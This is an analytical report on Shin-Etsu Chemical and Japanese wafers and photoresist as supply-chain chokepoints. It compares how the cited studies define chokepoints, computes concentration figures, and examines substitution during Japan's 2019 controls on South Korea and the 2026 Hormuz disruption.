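# Shin-Etsu Chemical and Japanese materials as chokepoints in studies of the chip supply chain

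## Shin-Etsu, its two key materials, and what the studies mean by a chokepoint

Shin-Etsu Chemical is a Tokyo company that makes two materials every advanced chip factory needs. One is the silicon wafer, the polished disc of very pure silicon on which a factory builds chips. The other is photoresist, or resist, a light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. Writers on chip policy often call such Japanese materials "chokepoints", a word that tends to combine three claims: that a few suppliers hold most of the market, that buyers would struggle to replace them, and that governments could therefore decide who gets advanced chips and the AI computing power that comes with them. A few suppliers can hold most of a market even if buyers could easily replace them, and governments may be unable to control who gets chips even if the first two claims are true.

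Chip materials are only part of Shin-Etsu's business. The company is also the world's largest producer of PVC, the plastic used in water pipes and window frames, and it makes silicones, rare earth magnets and synthetic pheromones that stop crop pests from mating. Shin-Etsu Chemical's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) ranked the company first in the world in silicon wafers and second in both photoresist and advanced photomask blanks, the raw plates for the stencils that carry a circuit pattern. These rankings come from the company's own research and are four years old, so they are better evidence that Shin-Etsu is among the leaders than of its exact place today. The group employs 26,000 people. In Shin-Etsu Chemical's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2025), the company's president described work on a new plant for advanced lithography products. Revenue in the latest full year was ¥2.573 trillion, almost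 unchanged from the year before, while profit fell by about a tenth, according to RTTNews' *Shin-Etsu Chemical Co., Ltd. Reports Decline In Full Year Income*.

### How a fab uses wafers and resist

Producers make wafers outside the fab, the industry's term for a chip factory. They melt purified silicon, grow it into a single cylindrical crystal, slice the crystal into discs and polish them. The silicon has to be about 1,000 times purer than the grade used in solar panels, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade body.

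The disc reaches the fab blank. The fab then builds the chip in layers, and Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, describe how it makes one of them. The three wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Slightly simplified, the sequence runs like this:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material over the wafer. This film will become a permanent part of the chip.
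2. A machine called a track coats the film with resist.
3. A lithography scanner projects light onto the resist in the pattern of a photomask, the plate that holds the circuit design for that layer. The light changes the resist where it lands, so that a chemical can wash those parts away.
4. An etching tool carves into the film wherever it now lies bare. The resist that is left protects the rest. (For some layers the fab fires atoms into the bare areas instead, to change their electrical properties.)
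5. The fab strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and polishes it flat, ready for the next film.

The silicon stays in the finished chip, but none of the resist does. The transistors sit in the surface of the wafer, with the metal wiring stacked above them. At the end of the process, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips. One wafer yields about a hundred large processors, or hundreds of thousands of very small, simple chips.

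A fab needs one wafer for each batch of chips, but a fresh coat of resist for every layer it patterns on that wafer. Estimates of the number of coats differ. Khan and colleagues say a chip has dozens of layers, while Varas and colleagues say the cycle repeats hundreds of times, which probably counts individual steps as well as patterned layers. The whole process takes 400 to 1,400 steps and about 12 weeks, or up to 20 weeks for advanced chips.

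Unlike machines such as scanners, which keep working for years after delivery, wafers and resist have to keep arriving, and a fab that runs out of either one stops. In a separate CSET paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) compares resist to a printer's ink cartridges. Wafers could similarly be compared to the paper.

Advanced fabs use wafers 300 mm across, while older lines use 150 mm or 200 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so each pass through the machines produces many more chips. Khan and colleagues found that 99.7 percent of the world's capacity for chips at 45 nm and below uses 300 mm wafers. (A figure such as 45 nm names a "node", or generation of manufacturing technology; smaller numbers are newer.) The 300 mm wafers also have to be smoother and purer than smaller ones, and producers learn how to make them that way largely through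 practice that nobody has written down. Studies of wafers as a strategic material are nearly always about the 300 mm size.

Resist also comes in different kinds, which cannot be substituted for one another because each is made for a particular lithography method. The two methods that matter for advanced chips are ArF immersion, which uses ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and a film of water between the lens and the wafer, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

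The difference in wavelength changes the chemistry. A particle of EUV light carries about 14 times the energy of a particle of ArF light. ArF light has just enough energy to trigger a molecule added to the resist for that purpose, which releases acid that makes the material around it soluble. The rest of the coating has to be transparent at 193 nm so that the light reaches the bottom, and it has to withstand the water. EUV light knocks electrons loose from nearly any atom it strikes, and those electrons scatter over a few nanometres and set off the reaction. Because each particle carries so much energy, a given dose contains far fewer of them, and chance variation in where they land can blur the pattern. An EUV resist therefore needs to absorb as much of the light as it can, whereas an ArF resist has to let most of it through.

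A fab may need both on the same wafer. Khan notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, combined the two methods in a later version of its 7 nm process. A supplier's overall rank in photoresist is weak evidence of its rank in any one product. Shin-Etsu's second place, for example, covers all photoresists, including those for older methods, which many more firms can make.

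### Three meanings of "chokepoint"

Khan defines a chokepoint most tightly, as an input that China needs to make advanced chips and that, for now, it can get only from the United States and its allies. This definition covers only China's weaknesses and treats the allies as a single supplier, so five resist makers in three allied countries can still add up to one chokepoint, provided that the three countries act together.

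Khan adds in an endnote that a chokepoint is sturdier when the item is a physical thing that is hard to steal or copy, is expensive, takes know-how that people carry in their heads, and comes from few suppliers. Resist fits the know-how criterion well. Khan and colleagues attribute China's dependence on imports to its firms' lack of experience and production technology, and to their limited access to some raw materials. Resist fits the expense criterion poorly, at least if Khan means the price of the item. The companion study puts the world resist market at $3.3 billion, less than one percent of the value of the chip market in 2019.

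Khan ranks resist above the 300 mm wafer, the product in which Shin-Etsu leads the world. He lists resist in his main table, among the chokepoints he considers most important, and the wafer only in an appendix of further, less important ones. Wafers also don't strictly fit his definition, since China made some 300 mm wafers at the time, though under one percent of the world's supply. For wafers to qualify, "only available from the United States and its allies" has to mean "almost only", or perhaps "only in the best grades".

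Khan's definition follows from his policy aim. He wants to keep China dependent on imported chips, so that the United States and its allies can refuse to sell them for uses such as military AI and surveillance while still selling them for ordinary commerce. He therefore proposes joint export controls on the inputs, including resist. His list covers things that only allies make, because those are what allies could withhold. The list is sensible for that purpose, but he did not intend it as a neutral account of where the supply chain is fragile.

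Varas and colleagues count more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65 percent of the world market, including photoresist and silicon wafers. Their list includes both Japanese dominance in materials and US dominance in chip-design software. They worry about a "single point of failure", a place where one earthquake, fire, power cut or political dispute could interrupt supply for everybody. One of their examples is the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which affected a quarter of the world's wafer production.

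The 65 percent test measures only concentration, not whether a buyer could switch, and the 2021 study acknowledges that the level of risk differs from point to point. The study separately argues that small markets can matter a great deal, because a fab cannot work around a missing specialty chemical, however little it costs. But that argument concerns particular materials and does not apply to all 50 points. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the 2021 count without making a new one.

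The two definitions give different results in some cases. China dominates the production of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, which is a vulnerability under a test of regional share. Khan discusses gallium at some length in terms of American reliance on imports and possible Chinese retaliation, but it cannot be a chokepoint in his sense because the supplier is China. The definitions also differ on Japan's 2019 decision to restrict exports of resist and two other chemicals to South Korea. Varas and colleagues list it with earthquakes and factory fires as a disruption to supply. Khan's definition excludes it because both countries belong to the group of allies that he treats as one supplier. This is a large omission for a company like Shin-Etsu, whose customers include fabs in allied countries.

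The SIA, which represents 98 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, had its own reasons for counting as it did. It sent the study to the US government with a formal submission on supply chains (Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) lists the main points of both). The study's central request is public money for fabs in the United States. The study estimates that a $50 billion programme would lead companies to build 19 fabs there over ten years, twice as many as they would otherwise. In 2022 Congress voted roughly that sum for chip manufacturing and research in the CHIPS and Science Act. The case for subsidy is stronger the more dangerous concentration looks, and the money would go to companies in the industry that commissioned the study. That doesn't make the count wrong, but it is a reason to check what each of the 50 points consists of before relying on the total.

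The main request would do little about materials, because a new fab in Arizona needs wafers and resist just as a fab in Taiwan does. Varas and colleagues also ask for more production sites and more sources of supply for some critical materials, but they give no figure for this comparable to the one for fabs.

The two camps disagree less about export controls than their definitions suggest. Varas and colleagues accept targeted controls on national security grounds but warn against broad unilateral US controls, which could cost American firms the sales that fund their research. Khan also opposes unilateral controls, citing an earlier BCG paper by two of the same authors. He favours subsidies for American fabs as well. The two camps disagree mainly about whether to preserve China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

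Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) uses concentration in a third way, as a source of political power. The book, by a historian, is a history of the industry rather than a policy proposal. According to the reviewer Squatrito, its thesis is that control over semiconductors now shapes economic strength and military power. The timing helped its reception. It came out a few days before the Biden administration announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, as noted in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*.

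Japanese materials have a small part in that argument. Miller follows a typical chip from country to country in his introduction, in a passage that Principus reproduces. Engineers in California and Israel design the chip with American software, and a plant in Taiwan buys "ultra-pure silicon wafers and specialized gases from Japan" to make it. Miller names Arm, the British designer of chip blueprints, but not the firms that sell the wafers or the gases, and he does not mention resist. He includes the wafers to help show that no country makes an advanced chip by itself. Just before this, he argues that other countries have done well by tying themselves closely to Silicon Valley's supply chains rather than trying to match it alone.

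Miller finds power concentrated mostly elsewhere. In Squatrito's account, the book's supply chain runs from American design software and Nvidia's AI chips to the single Dutch maker of EUV machines and the fabs of Taiwan. Even in a talk to a Japanese audience, summarised in RIETI's *"Chip War" and Its Implications for Japanese Industrial and Security Policies*, the threat to supply chains that Miller discussed was Chinese military power around the Taiwan Strait. *Chip War* is good support for the view that chips confer power on whoever controls their production, but it offers little to show that Shin-Etsu, or Japan through Shin-Etsu, holds that kind of power.

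A chokepoint, in the plain sense, is a step that nobody can bypass and that few firms supply. An earthquake can expose one. A lever is a chokepoint that a government can use to change what another country or company is able to do. To show that a chokepoint is a lever, one would also need to show that the government has legal authority over the supplier, that the target cannot buy elsewhere in time, and that other supplying countries will go along.

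## Market concentration: what the figures count

Concentration is the easiest of the three claims about Japanese materials to quantify. Khan and colleagues put Japanese companies' share of the world market at 56 percent for silicon wafers and 90 percent for photoresist. In wafers, Taiwan follows with 16 percent, Europe with 14, South Korea with 10 and China with 4. The figures are for 2019, and each company's sales count towards the country where it is headquartered. The study lists Shin-Etsu among the key firms in both markets but doesn't give its share of either.

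Both markets are small compared with the chip market they supply. Wafer sales of $10.9 billion were about 2.5 percent of the value of the chips sold in 2019. The study's main table has no row for resist, for lack of data, and includes its value in that of the fabs. This makes Japan look weaker than it is, because Japanese resist is credited to the countries whose firms run the fabs.

A share of 56 or 90 percent depends on four choices about what to count. The share can be a firm's or a country's. A country's share can refer to its companies, its plants or its customers. The market can include all wafers and resist, or only the grades that advanced chips need. The share can be measured in money or volume.

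### Firm or country

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier with the whole market scores 10,000, and a hundred equal suppliers score 100. If each country counts as one supplier, the wafer shares above give:

56² + 16² + 14² + 10² + 4² = 3,704

An endnote in the same study makes it possible to repeat the sum by company. It gives the 2019 revenues of the five largest wafer makers, which add up to $11.0 billion. If that was 96 percent of the market, with Chinese firms holding the other 4 percent, the shares come out like this:

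| Company | Headquarters | 2019 revenue | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin-Etsu | Japan | $3.5 billion | 30.5% | 933 |
| SUMCO | Japan | $2.9 billion | 25.3% | 641 |
| GlobalWafers | Taiwan | $1.9 billion | 16.6% | 275 |
| Siltronic | Germany | $1.6 billion | 14.0% | 195 |
| SK Siltron | South Korea | $1.1 billion | 9.6% | 92 |

The squares, taken before rounding, add up to about 2,140. (The Chinese firms hardly matter here. Even a single company with all 4 percent would add only 16.)

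The company index is lower than the country index because it counts Shin-Etsu and SUMCO separately. The squares of their market shares add up to 1,574, while the square of their combined share is about 3,120. That difference accounts for nearly the whole gap between the two indexes, since Taiwan, Germany and South Korea each have only one large wafer maker.

The study doesn't state Shin-Etsu's share of the wafer market, but the revenues in the table imply a little over 30 percent in 2019. This is a rough estimate, because the five revenues add up to slightly more than $10.9 billion, the study's figure for the entire market, perhaps because the companies' financial years don't match the market survey's. Dividing Shin-Etsu's revenue by $10.9 billion instead of the five-company total would give 32 percent.

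Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration across the whole AI supply chain and gives two ways to read a concentration index. The first is to divide 10,000 by the index, which gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For wafers, this is 4.7 companies or 2.7 countries. The second is to compare the index with 1,800, the threshold above which US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated. Wafers are above it whether measured by company or by country, although the company score is below the 2,500 threshold that the authorities used before 2023.

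Which index to use depends on the risk being studied. The company index suits questions such as whether Shin-Etsu could raise its prices. The country index is better for studying an export ban by Tokyo, which could cover both Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. Neither is much use for studying earthquake risk, because a company's plants may be close together or spread across several continents.

The choice between counting by country and counting by company matters even more for resist. A Japanese share of 90 percent gives a country index of at least 8,100. Khan and colleagues list five Japanese makers without their shares. If the five split the 90 percent equally, they would contribute only 1,620 to a company index, less than the figure for wafers. The real split is surely uneven, which would make the index higher, but it is quite possible that resist is much more concentrated than wafers by country and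 no more concentrated by company.

Akimitsu gives EUV lithography machines, which come from one company, a score of 10,000. The packaging step that joins AI chips to their memory scores 8,100, the memory itself 4,174 and chip-design software 2,030. A score of about 2,140 would put wafers close to the software, among the less concentrated parts of chip production. Akimitsu doesn't calculate an index for wafers and reports only that five firms hold 90 percent of the market. If those firms divided that 90 percent in their 2019 proportions, the index would be about 1,880, just above the American threshold.

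The paper's main finding is that concentration rises from AI models back towards raw materials. Part of that rise may come from Akimitsu scoring chip suppliers by company but minerals by country. Scoring wafers by country instead of by company adds more than 1,500 points. Akimitsu finds a larger gap for the developers of leading AI models, who score around 500 by company and more than 5,000 by country.

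A high index also doesn't mean that a supplier can do much damage by raising prices. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If the price of every wafer doubled, chips would cost roughly 2.5 percent more. Concentration in wafers is dangerous mainly because deliveries could stop.

### Headquarters, plant or buyer

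Ownership can be a poor guide to where a material comes from. GlobalWafers counts as Taiwanese, but Khan and colleagues note that it also has plants in Japan, Italy, Malaysia, South Korea and the United States. Siltronic counts as European but manufactures partly in Singapore. The study lists Okmetic, a Finnish wafer maker, as Chinese because a Chinese state fund bought it. Okmetic's revenue of about $91 million equals a fifth of the value of China's 4 percent share, so some of the wafers counted as Chinese may well be made in Finland.

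Counting market share by company headquarters credits a plant's output to its owner's home country, even if the plant was built abroad to reduce reliance on that country. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2024 report describes a 300 mm wafer plant that GlobalWafers was building in Texas. A headquarters count would add its output to Taiwan's share and leave the United States at zero. The report also mentions a new resist line in South Korea, which Dongwoo Fine Chem announced partly to reduce the country's reliance on imports from Japan. Dongwoo is a subsidiary of Japan's Sumitomo, according to a 2019 staff paper from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), so a headquarters count would add the new line's output to Japan's share.

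Headquarters are probably a better guide to where the most advanced resists are made. According to the SIA report, makers of EUV resist are reluctant to produce it far from their main plants because they fear leaks of know-how and find it hard to maintain quality. One exception is JSR, a Japanese rival of Shin-Etsu, which set up a joint venture in Belgium to make EUV resist. Older resists are more likely to be made near the fabs.

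The SIA report's headline figures for materials give Japan only 12 percent of the world market, Taiwan 28 percent, and China and South Korea 18 percent each. According to the notes, these are shares of company revenue by headquarters, which is very hard to believe. The same report values wafers and resist together at $19.5 billion, out of $64 billion for all chip materials. If Japanese firms held just 56 percent of that $19.5 billion, those sales alone would give them 17 percent of the total.

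The figures almost certainly show where the buyers are. SEMI (2023), the trade association for chip equipment and materials makers, published a table of 2022 materials sales by the region that consumed the materials. Rounded to whole numbers, its seven shares are 28, 18, 18, 12, 10, 9 and 6 percent. The SIA exhibit has the same seven numbers, but it seems to have swapped SEMI's 10 percent for Japan and 12 percent for the "rest of world". The exhibit lists SEMI among its sources, and the $64 billion market size matches the total for 2021 that SEMI (2022) first published.

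Taiwan ranks first in such a table because it has so many fabs. A few pages later, the SIA report contradicts its own exhibit by stating that most leading materials companies are based in Japan, the United States and the EU. The 12 percent figure does not measure Japan's strength as a supplier.

Whether a material counts as concentrated also depends on how the region is defined. On the CSET figures, Japan has 56 percent of the wafer market, which is below the 65 percent threshold that Varas and colleagues apply to a single region. But they describe wafer and resist suppliers as concentrated in "China and East Asia", and wafers easily pass the threshold for that region, since Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China together have 86 percent. Resist passes on Japan's share alone. Combining East Asian shares makes some sense for assessing earthquake risk, because much of the area is exposed, but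 little sense for export controls, because the total includes both China and the countries that might restrict sales to it.

### Which product, and in what unit

Japan's share of the supply of hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning, depends heavily on the grade being counted. The USITC paper reports that Japan makes less than 5 percent of the world's supply, but cites press reports that it makes 70 percent of the supply used for etching chips. Both figures can be true because Japanese firms import crude hydrogen fluoride from China and purify it to a standard that advanced fabs accept.

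The 56 percent figure for wafers covers all sizes, though advanced chips need 300 mm wafers. Khan and colleagues do not break that size down by country, but they report that China's share falls from 4 percent of all wafers to under 1 percent at 300 mm, so other countries' combined share is slightly higher.

For resist, the category is wider than it looks. The $3.3 billion that Khan and colleagues give for the market appears to include ancillary chemicals, such as the developers that wash away exposed resist. An endnote says that resists for lithography account for only $1.6 billion, and breaks that down by method:

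- ArF immersion: $720 million
- KrF, an older method: $330 million
- dry ArF, without the film of water: $300 million
- g-line and i-line, older still: $250 million
- EUV: $10 million

EUV resist was about 0.6 percent of the lithography resist market. Japan's 90 percent share and Shin-Etsu's rank would have barely changed whether one company sold all of the EUV resist or none of it. ArF immersion resist, at 45 percent, affected the total far more. The EUV figure must now be badly out of date, since fabs were only starting to use EUV in volume in 2019.

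Neither Khan and colleagues nor the USITC paper gives Shin-Etsu's share of EUV or ArF immersion resist. According to the USITC paper, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, another Japanese firm, offered EUV resists in 2019, while Shin-Etsu didn't advertise any. This is only weak evidence that Shin-Etsu sold none, because makers tailor these resists to each customer and have little need to advertise them.

The USITC paper also cites a 2017 market survey in which four firms, only two of them Japanese, held more than 75 percent of the photoresist market. If Japan had 90 percent, the two foreign firms would have shared at most 10 percent, and Shin-Etsu would have been smaller than either of them. That is hard to reconcile with its ranking second a few years later. The survey also covered ancillary chemicals, so it probably measured a different market.

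Market share also depends on whether it is measured by revenue, number of wafers or wafer area. If one firm sells a million 300 mm wafers and another sells a million 200 mm wafers, each has half the market by number, but the first has 69 percent by area. Revenue shares also depend on prices and exchange rates, so a weaker yen reduces a Japanese company's share in dollars even if it ships as much as before. Khan and colleagues say they used both financial statements and production capacities for their wafer shares. The revenues in the table above reproduce those shares almost exactly, so it is safest to read the 56 percent as a share of revenue.

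### Where the numbers come from

The 90 percent figure for resist is weakly sourced. Khan and colleagues took it from a Reuters factbox of July 2019, written as Japan was tightening controls on exports to South Korea. The factbox, which also ran in Japan Today as *The high-tech materials at the heart of a Japan-S.Korea row*, attributes the figure to an unnamed "government report" and doesn't give a year or define the market. It says that Japan "produces" around 90 percent, which seems to refer to production located in Japan, whereas the CSET shares are assigned by company headquarters. The USITC paper cites the same factbox, so its 90 percent figure isn't independent confirmation.

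The Heritage Foundation (2019), a Washington think tank, puts Japan's share of the world's resist supply at 92 percent. A month earlier, CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019) had given 92 percent as Japan's share of South Korea's resist imports and 90 percent as its share of the world market. For fluorinated polyimide, a material for displays, both sources give 94 percent, but Heritage applies it to world supply and CGTN to Korean imports. Heritage probably mistook the import shares for world shares.

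Every source agrees that Japan dominates resist, and trade data in the USITC paper confirm it, showing that over 90 percent of South Korea's resist imports in 2018 came from Japan. But the 90 percent figure is only approximate, and it is at least seven years old.

The wafer figures are better sourced, because they rest on company accounts, but they are just as old. Akimitsu's figure of 90 percent for the top five firms looks newer, since a note to the paper's table dates it to 2025 and credits "analyst estimates". But the text cites Khan and colleagues, whose data imply about 96 percent for the same five firms. Without knowing who the analysts were, one can't tell whether the leaders have lost market share since 2019 or the market was measured differently.

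Figures in CSET's Supply Chain Explorer, an online guide to the chip industry from October 2022, can also be older than they look. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an undated post on the Explorer's site, Lin writes that the guide's data come from around 2021 and that an updated version is "nearing completion". Some of the numbers are probably older. Lin quotes American shares of 96 percent in chip-design software and 52 percent in reusable chip designs, and a British share of 43 percent in the latter, all of which match the figures that Khan and colleagues published for 2019. Lin didn't expect the update to change any of the quoted numbers dramatically. The wafer figures may change more, because five Chinese-owned producers were already making 300 mm wafers, or planning to, in 2018.

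## Substitutability: how hard the materials are to replace

A firm can hold most of a market because nobody else can make the product, or because its version is a little better or cheaper. The share looks the same either way, but only in the first case would customers be stuck without it. Hydrogen fluoride is a good example. Japanese firms reportedly make 70 percent of what the world uses for etching chips, yet Taiwan, the home of TSMC, imported only $1.1 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2018, against $87 million from China. The figures come from Goodman, Kim and VerWey's *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (2019), the USITC staff paper. The three suggest that Taiwanese firms may buy crude Chinese material and purify it themselves, as Japanese firms do. (At least one producer in Taiwan seems to have a Japanese parent or partner, so Taiwan may be less independent than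 the trade data imply.)

### What makes replacement hard

Producers make crude hydrogen fluoride through a simple reaction between the mineral fluorspar and sulfuric acid. The result contains traces of arsenic, phosphorus and silicon. Fabs add tiny, measured doses of some elements to silicon, so an accidental dose can degrade a chip or stop it working. Removing the traces and making every batch the same is difficult, and Goodman and colleagues credit Japanese firms with the technology for both. Much of this knowledge is secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how close a rival is to catching up. According to *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain*, a commentary from the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, companies may hesitate to share such information even with their own government.

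A good enough material still has to pass qualification, the testing a fab does before it accepts a new material for production. For resist, Goodman and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows. The fab sends its requirements to a resist maker and asks for samples. It screens them and sends the best back for refinement, which takes weeks or months. The maker then needs several more months to show that it can produce the chosen version in volume at consistent quality. Changing supplier means repeating the whole process, even if the new resist nominally has the same formula.

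Suppliers also match resists to manufacturing processes much more closely than the broad categories of EUV and ArF immersion suggest. They tailor EUV resists to the customer, application and manufacturing process, so a rival's spare capacity is little immediate help to a chipmaker. Suppliers depend on their customers too, because one that loses a customer may find no other buyer for that resist in the short term. Goodman and colleagues thought DuPont and EMD, two Western firms that had given up developing EUV resist, would need several years to restart.

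A fab that buys resist from two makers is less protected from shortages than it looks if both makers buy the same solvent from the same region. A maker that changes its solvent may also have to requalify its resist. TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026), citing the Korean outlet The Elec, reports that this usually takes about a year at Samsung and SK Hynix, and longer for leading-edge processes.

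### How long a fab can keep running

Against these barriers a fab has its stocks and any other suppliers it has already qualified. The time it can run after a cut-off is:

T = S / (u(1 − r))

Here S is the stock, u is the amount the fab uses each month, and r is the share of that amount it can get from other sources. For illustration, suppose a fab holds three months' stock. It can run for three months with no replacement (r = 0), or six if other sources cover half its needs (r = 0.5).

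The formula is optimistic because it assumes r is available from the first day. If the same fab needed two months to arrange replacements for half its needs, it would have one month's stock left, which would last two more months, for a total of four. If a new resist took a year to qualify, three months' stock would last that long only if suppliers the fab already used covered 75 percent of its needs.

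Resist also expires, so a fab can't solve the problem by stockpiling more of it. Goodman and colleagues cite estimates of three to six months for its shelf life, so the last of the stock in the six-month example would be at or past its limit. A fab also uses several resists, each with its own T, and the shortest T determines when it has to stop making any chip that needs them all.

Japanese suppliers' plants abroad can keep supplying nearby fabs in some emergencies, such as an earthquake in Japan. In 2019 JSR had chip-material plants in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's plants were similarly spread out. Such plants are less useful if they depend on Japanese ingredients, or if they make only older resists, as some of Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's may have done.

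### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. The government cited national security. Analysts mostly saw the requirement as a response to a 2018 ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the colonial period. Industry sources feared a licence might take three months, about as long as a stock of resist lasts.

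Goodman and colleagues calculate that each month South Korea bought about $33.6 million of the three materials from Japan and exported $8.4 billion of chips and display parts. If production had stopped completely, Korean exporters would have lost about 250 times as much as Japanese ones.

That didn't happen. Japan approved some shipments of resist and hydrogen fluoride in August, and Goodman and colleagues, writing in October, still treated a production stoppage as hypothetical. In *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024), Younghoon Kim, a UCLA economist and not the Kim who co-wrote the USITC paper, reports that Japan never blocked exports under the controls. Japan eased the rules for resist in December 2019 and officially lifted the controls in June 2023. The episode therefore shows what buyers do when they fear a cut-off, but it is only weak evidence of how they would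 cope with a real one.

Korean buyers treated the three materials very differently. The table gives Kim's figures for the value of imports from Japan, with the monthly average for January 2018 to June 2019 set at 100.

| Material | July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of Korean imports, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 192 | 110 | 93.6% → 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 83 | 44.6% → 39.9% |
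| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 12 | 42.8% → 10.9% |

Korean firms stockpiled resist, buying almost twice the usual amount in July, cutting back sharply two months later, and returning to the old rate after a year. Kim leaves Belgium out of the resist shares, concluding that Japanese resist was reaching Korea through Belgium. Belgium's share of Korean resist imports rose by about 7 percentage points, and Samsung bought six to ten months' worth from a supplier there, presumably taking delivery in stages because of the shelf life. But that supplier belonged to Japan's JSR, and Japanese resist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. The trade data combine all kinds of resist, so they can't show what happened to EUV resist.

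Hydrogen fluoride is the clearest case of replacement. Kim attributes the drop in Korea's imports from Japan to a swift move to other sources, but they fell by more than 80 percent in the month of the announcement, too soon for fabs to have qualified many new suppliers. Delays in licensing probably account for some of the drop. In the USITC paper's monthly data, imports from Japan were close to zero in August, while those from Taiwan had risen by only $2.2 million since June, less than half of what Japan used to supply. Korean firms must have covered the rest by running down stocks, buying from domestic producers or using less.

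Chinese imports did not fill the gap later either. China's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose by 20 percentage points, but the value of imports from China fell by about 35 percent. Kim's figures imply that South Korea's total imports of the chemical roughly halved, which suggests that domestic production was the main replacement. *Bolstering and Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Lee 2023) names two Korean companies, Soulbrain and SK Materials, that made progress in producing hydrogen fluoride.

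The figures for Japan's share of Korean polyimide imports are hard to interpret. Kim's figure is less than half of the 94 percent cited earlier, which Korea's trade association also gave to Goodman and colleagues, but the customs category Kim uses must include a lot of other plastics. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) supports the overall pattern. It finds that the controls caused a large fall in Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, but not of the other two materials.

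Kim also built a model to explain why buyers stockpiled one material and replaced another. In it, a producer combines inputs from Japan and elsewhere and decides how much of each to stock. Fear that Japan will refuse a shipment encourages the producer to stockpile, while the cost of extra paperwork encourages it to switch. The outcome depends heavily on how much of the material came from Japan at the start. The model reproduces the pattern even when all three materials are equally easy to substitute.

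This result may not justify using market share to measure dependence. A country may buy 94 percent of its resist from Japan because the alternatives are poor, so the high share could result from the difficulty of replacing the resist. The model also leaves out qualification, since a replacement arrives two weeks after the producer orders it and can be used at once. The model therefore explains which way buyers moved better than how quickly a fab could change its resist.

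Over a longer period, South Korea did reduce its imports from Japan. Lee cites government figures showing that Japan's share of the country's imports of chip-production materials fell from 34.4 percent in 2018 to 24.9 percent in 2022. This fall overstates the loss for Japanese companies, because resist they make in South Korea doesn't count as an import. Japanese-owned Dongwoo spent ¥10 billion on an EUV resist line there in 2021, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo decided to make EUV resist in Incheon. Lee adds that some Japanese firms sent restricted materials through the United States, and those shipments may count as American.

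The Korean government had responded to the controls with a programme to make key materials at home. It is uncertain how much of the change the programme caused. Koo argues in *Securitizing high-technology industries* that ideology rather than science determined the programme's goals and tools.

### The Strait of Hormuz closure, 2026

The war between the United States and Iran disrupted the supply of ingredients for resist. Refineries make naphtha from crude oil. Chemical plants crack the naphtha at high temperature to get propylene, turn that into propylene oxide, and use the oxide to make PGME and PGMEA, two solvents that resist makers need. Japan gets more than 40 percent of its naphtha from the Middle East, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed from early March 2026.

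By late April, major Japanese resist makers had warned, or were preparing to warn, Samsung and SK Hynix of trouble getting raw materials, according to TrendForce's sources. Shin-Etsu supplies both companies. A second resist supplier would have offered little protection, since rival makers need the same solvents. So do makers of thinners, anti-reflective coatings and an adhesive used to make high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits beside AI processors. Resist makers considered buying solvent from South Korea or China, but that could have required the year of requalification described above.

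Reports conflict on how far resist output fell. DIGITIMES's *Strait of Hormuz disruption puts semiconductor supply chains at risk*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a sharp reduction but gave no figure for any company. Shin-Etsu did cut PVC production in March, which Argus Media's *Japan's Shin-Etsu reduces domestic PVC production* (2026) attributes to a shortage of ethylene, another product of naphtha. DIGITIMES also reported that in April the company announced price rises of at least 10 percent for its silicones.

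Shin-Etsu's results make a collapse in its chip materials output unlikely. Its electronics materials business made a record profit from April to June, with strong wafer shipments, according to TechNews's *矽晶圓出貨強勁 信越化學「電子材料」獲利創新高* (2026). From April to September, operating profit from semiconductor materials rose 28 percent and demand grew for both wafers and resist, according to DIGITIMES's *AI需求推升信越化學獲利 半導體材料營益增28%* (2026). A smaller drop in resist output is still possible, because wafer sales or higher prices could have offset its effect on profit.

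The war ended in June after 106 days. *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock* (Chen, 2026) described suppliers of chip materials rebuilding depleted stocks and trying to recover extra costs from customers. On 1 July, *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (Chiang, 2026) reported no direct shortage of chips so far, though higher input costs were spreading. A week later, News On Japan's *Thinner Prices More Than Double as Naphtha Shock Eases but Costs Bite* described the naphtha shortage as easing.

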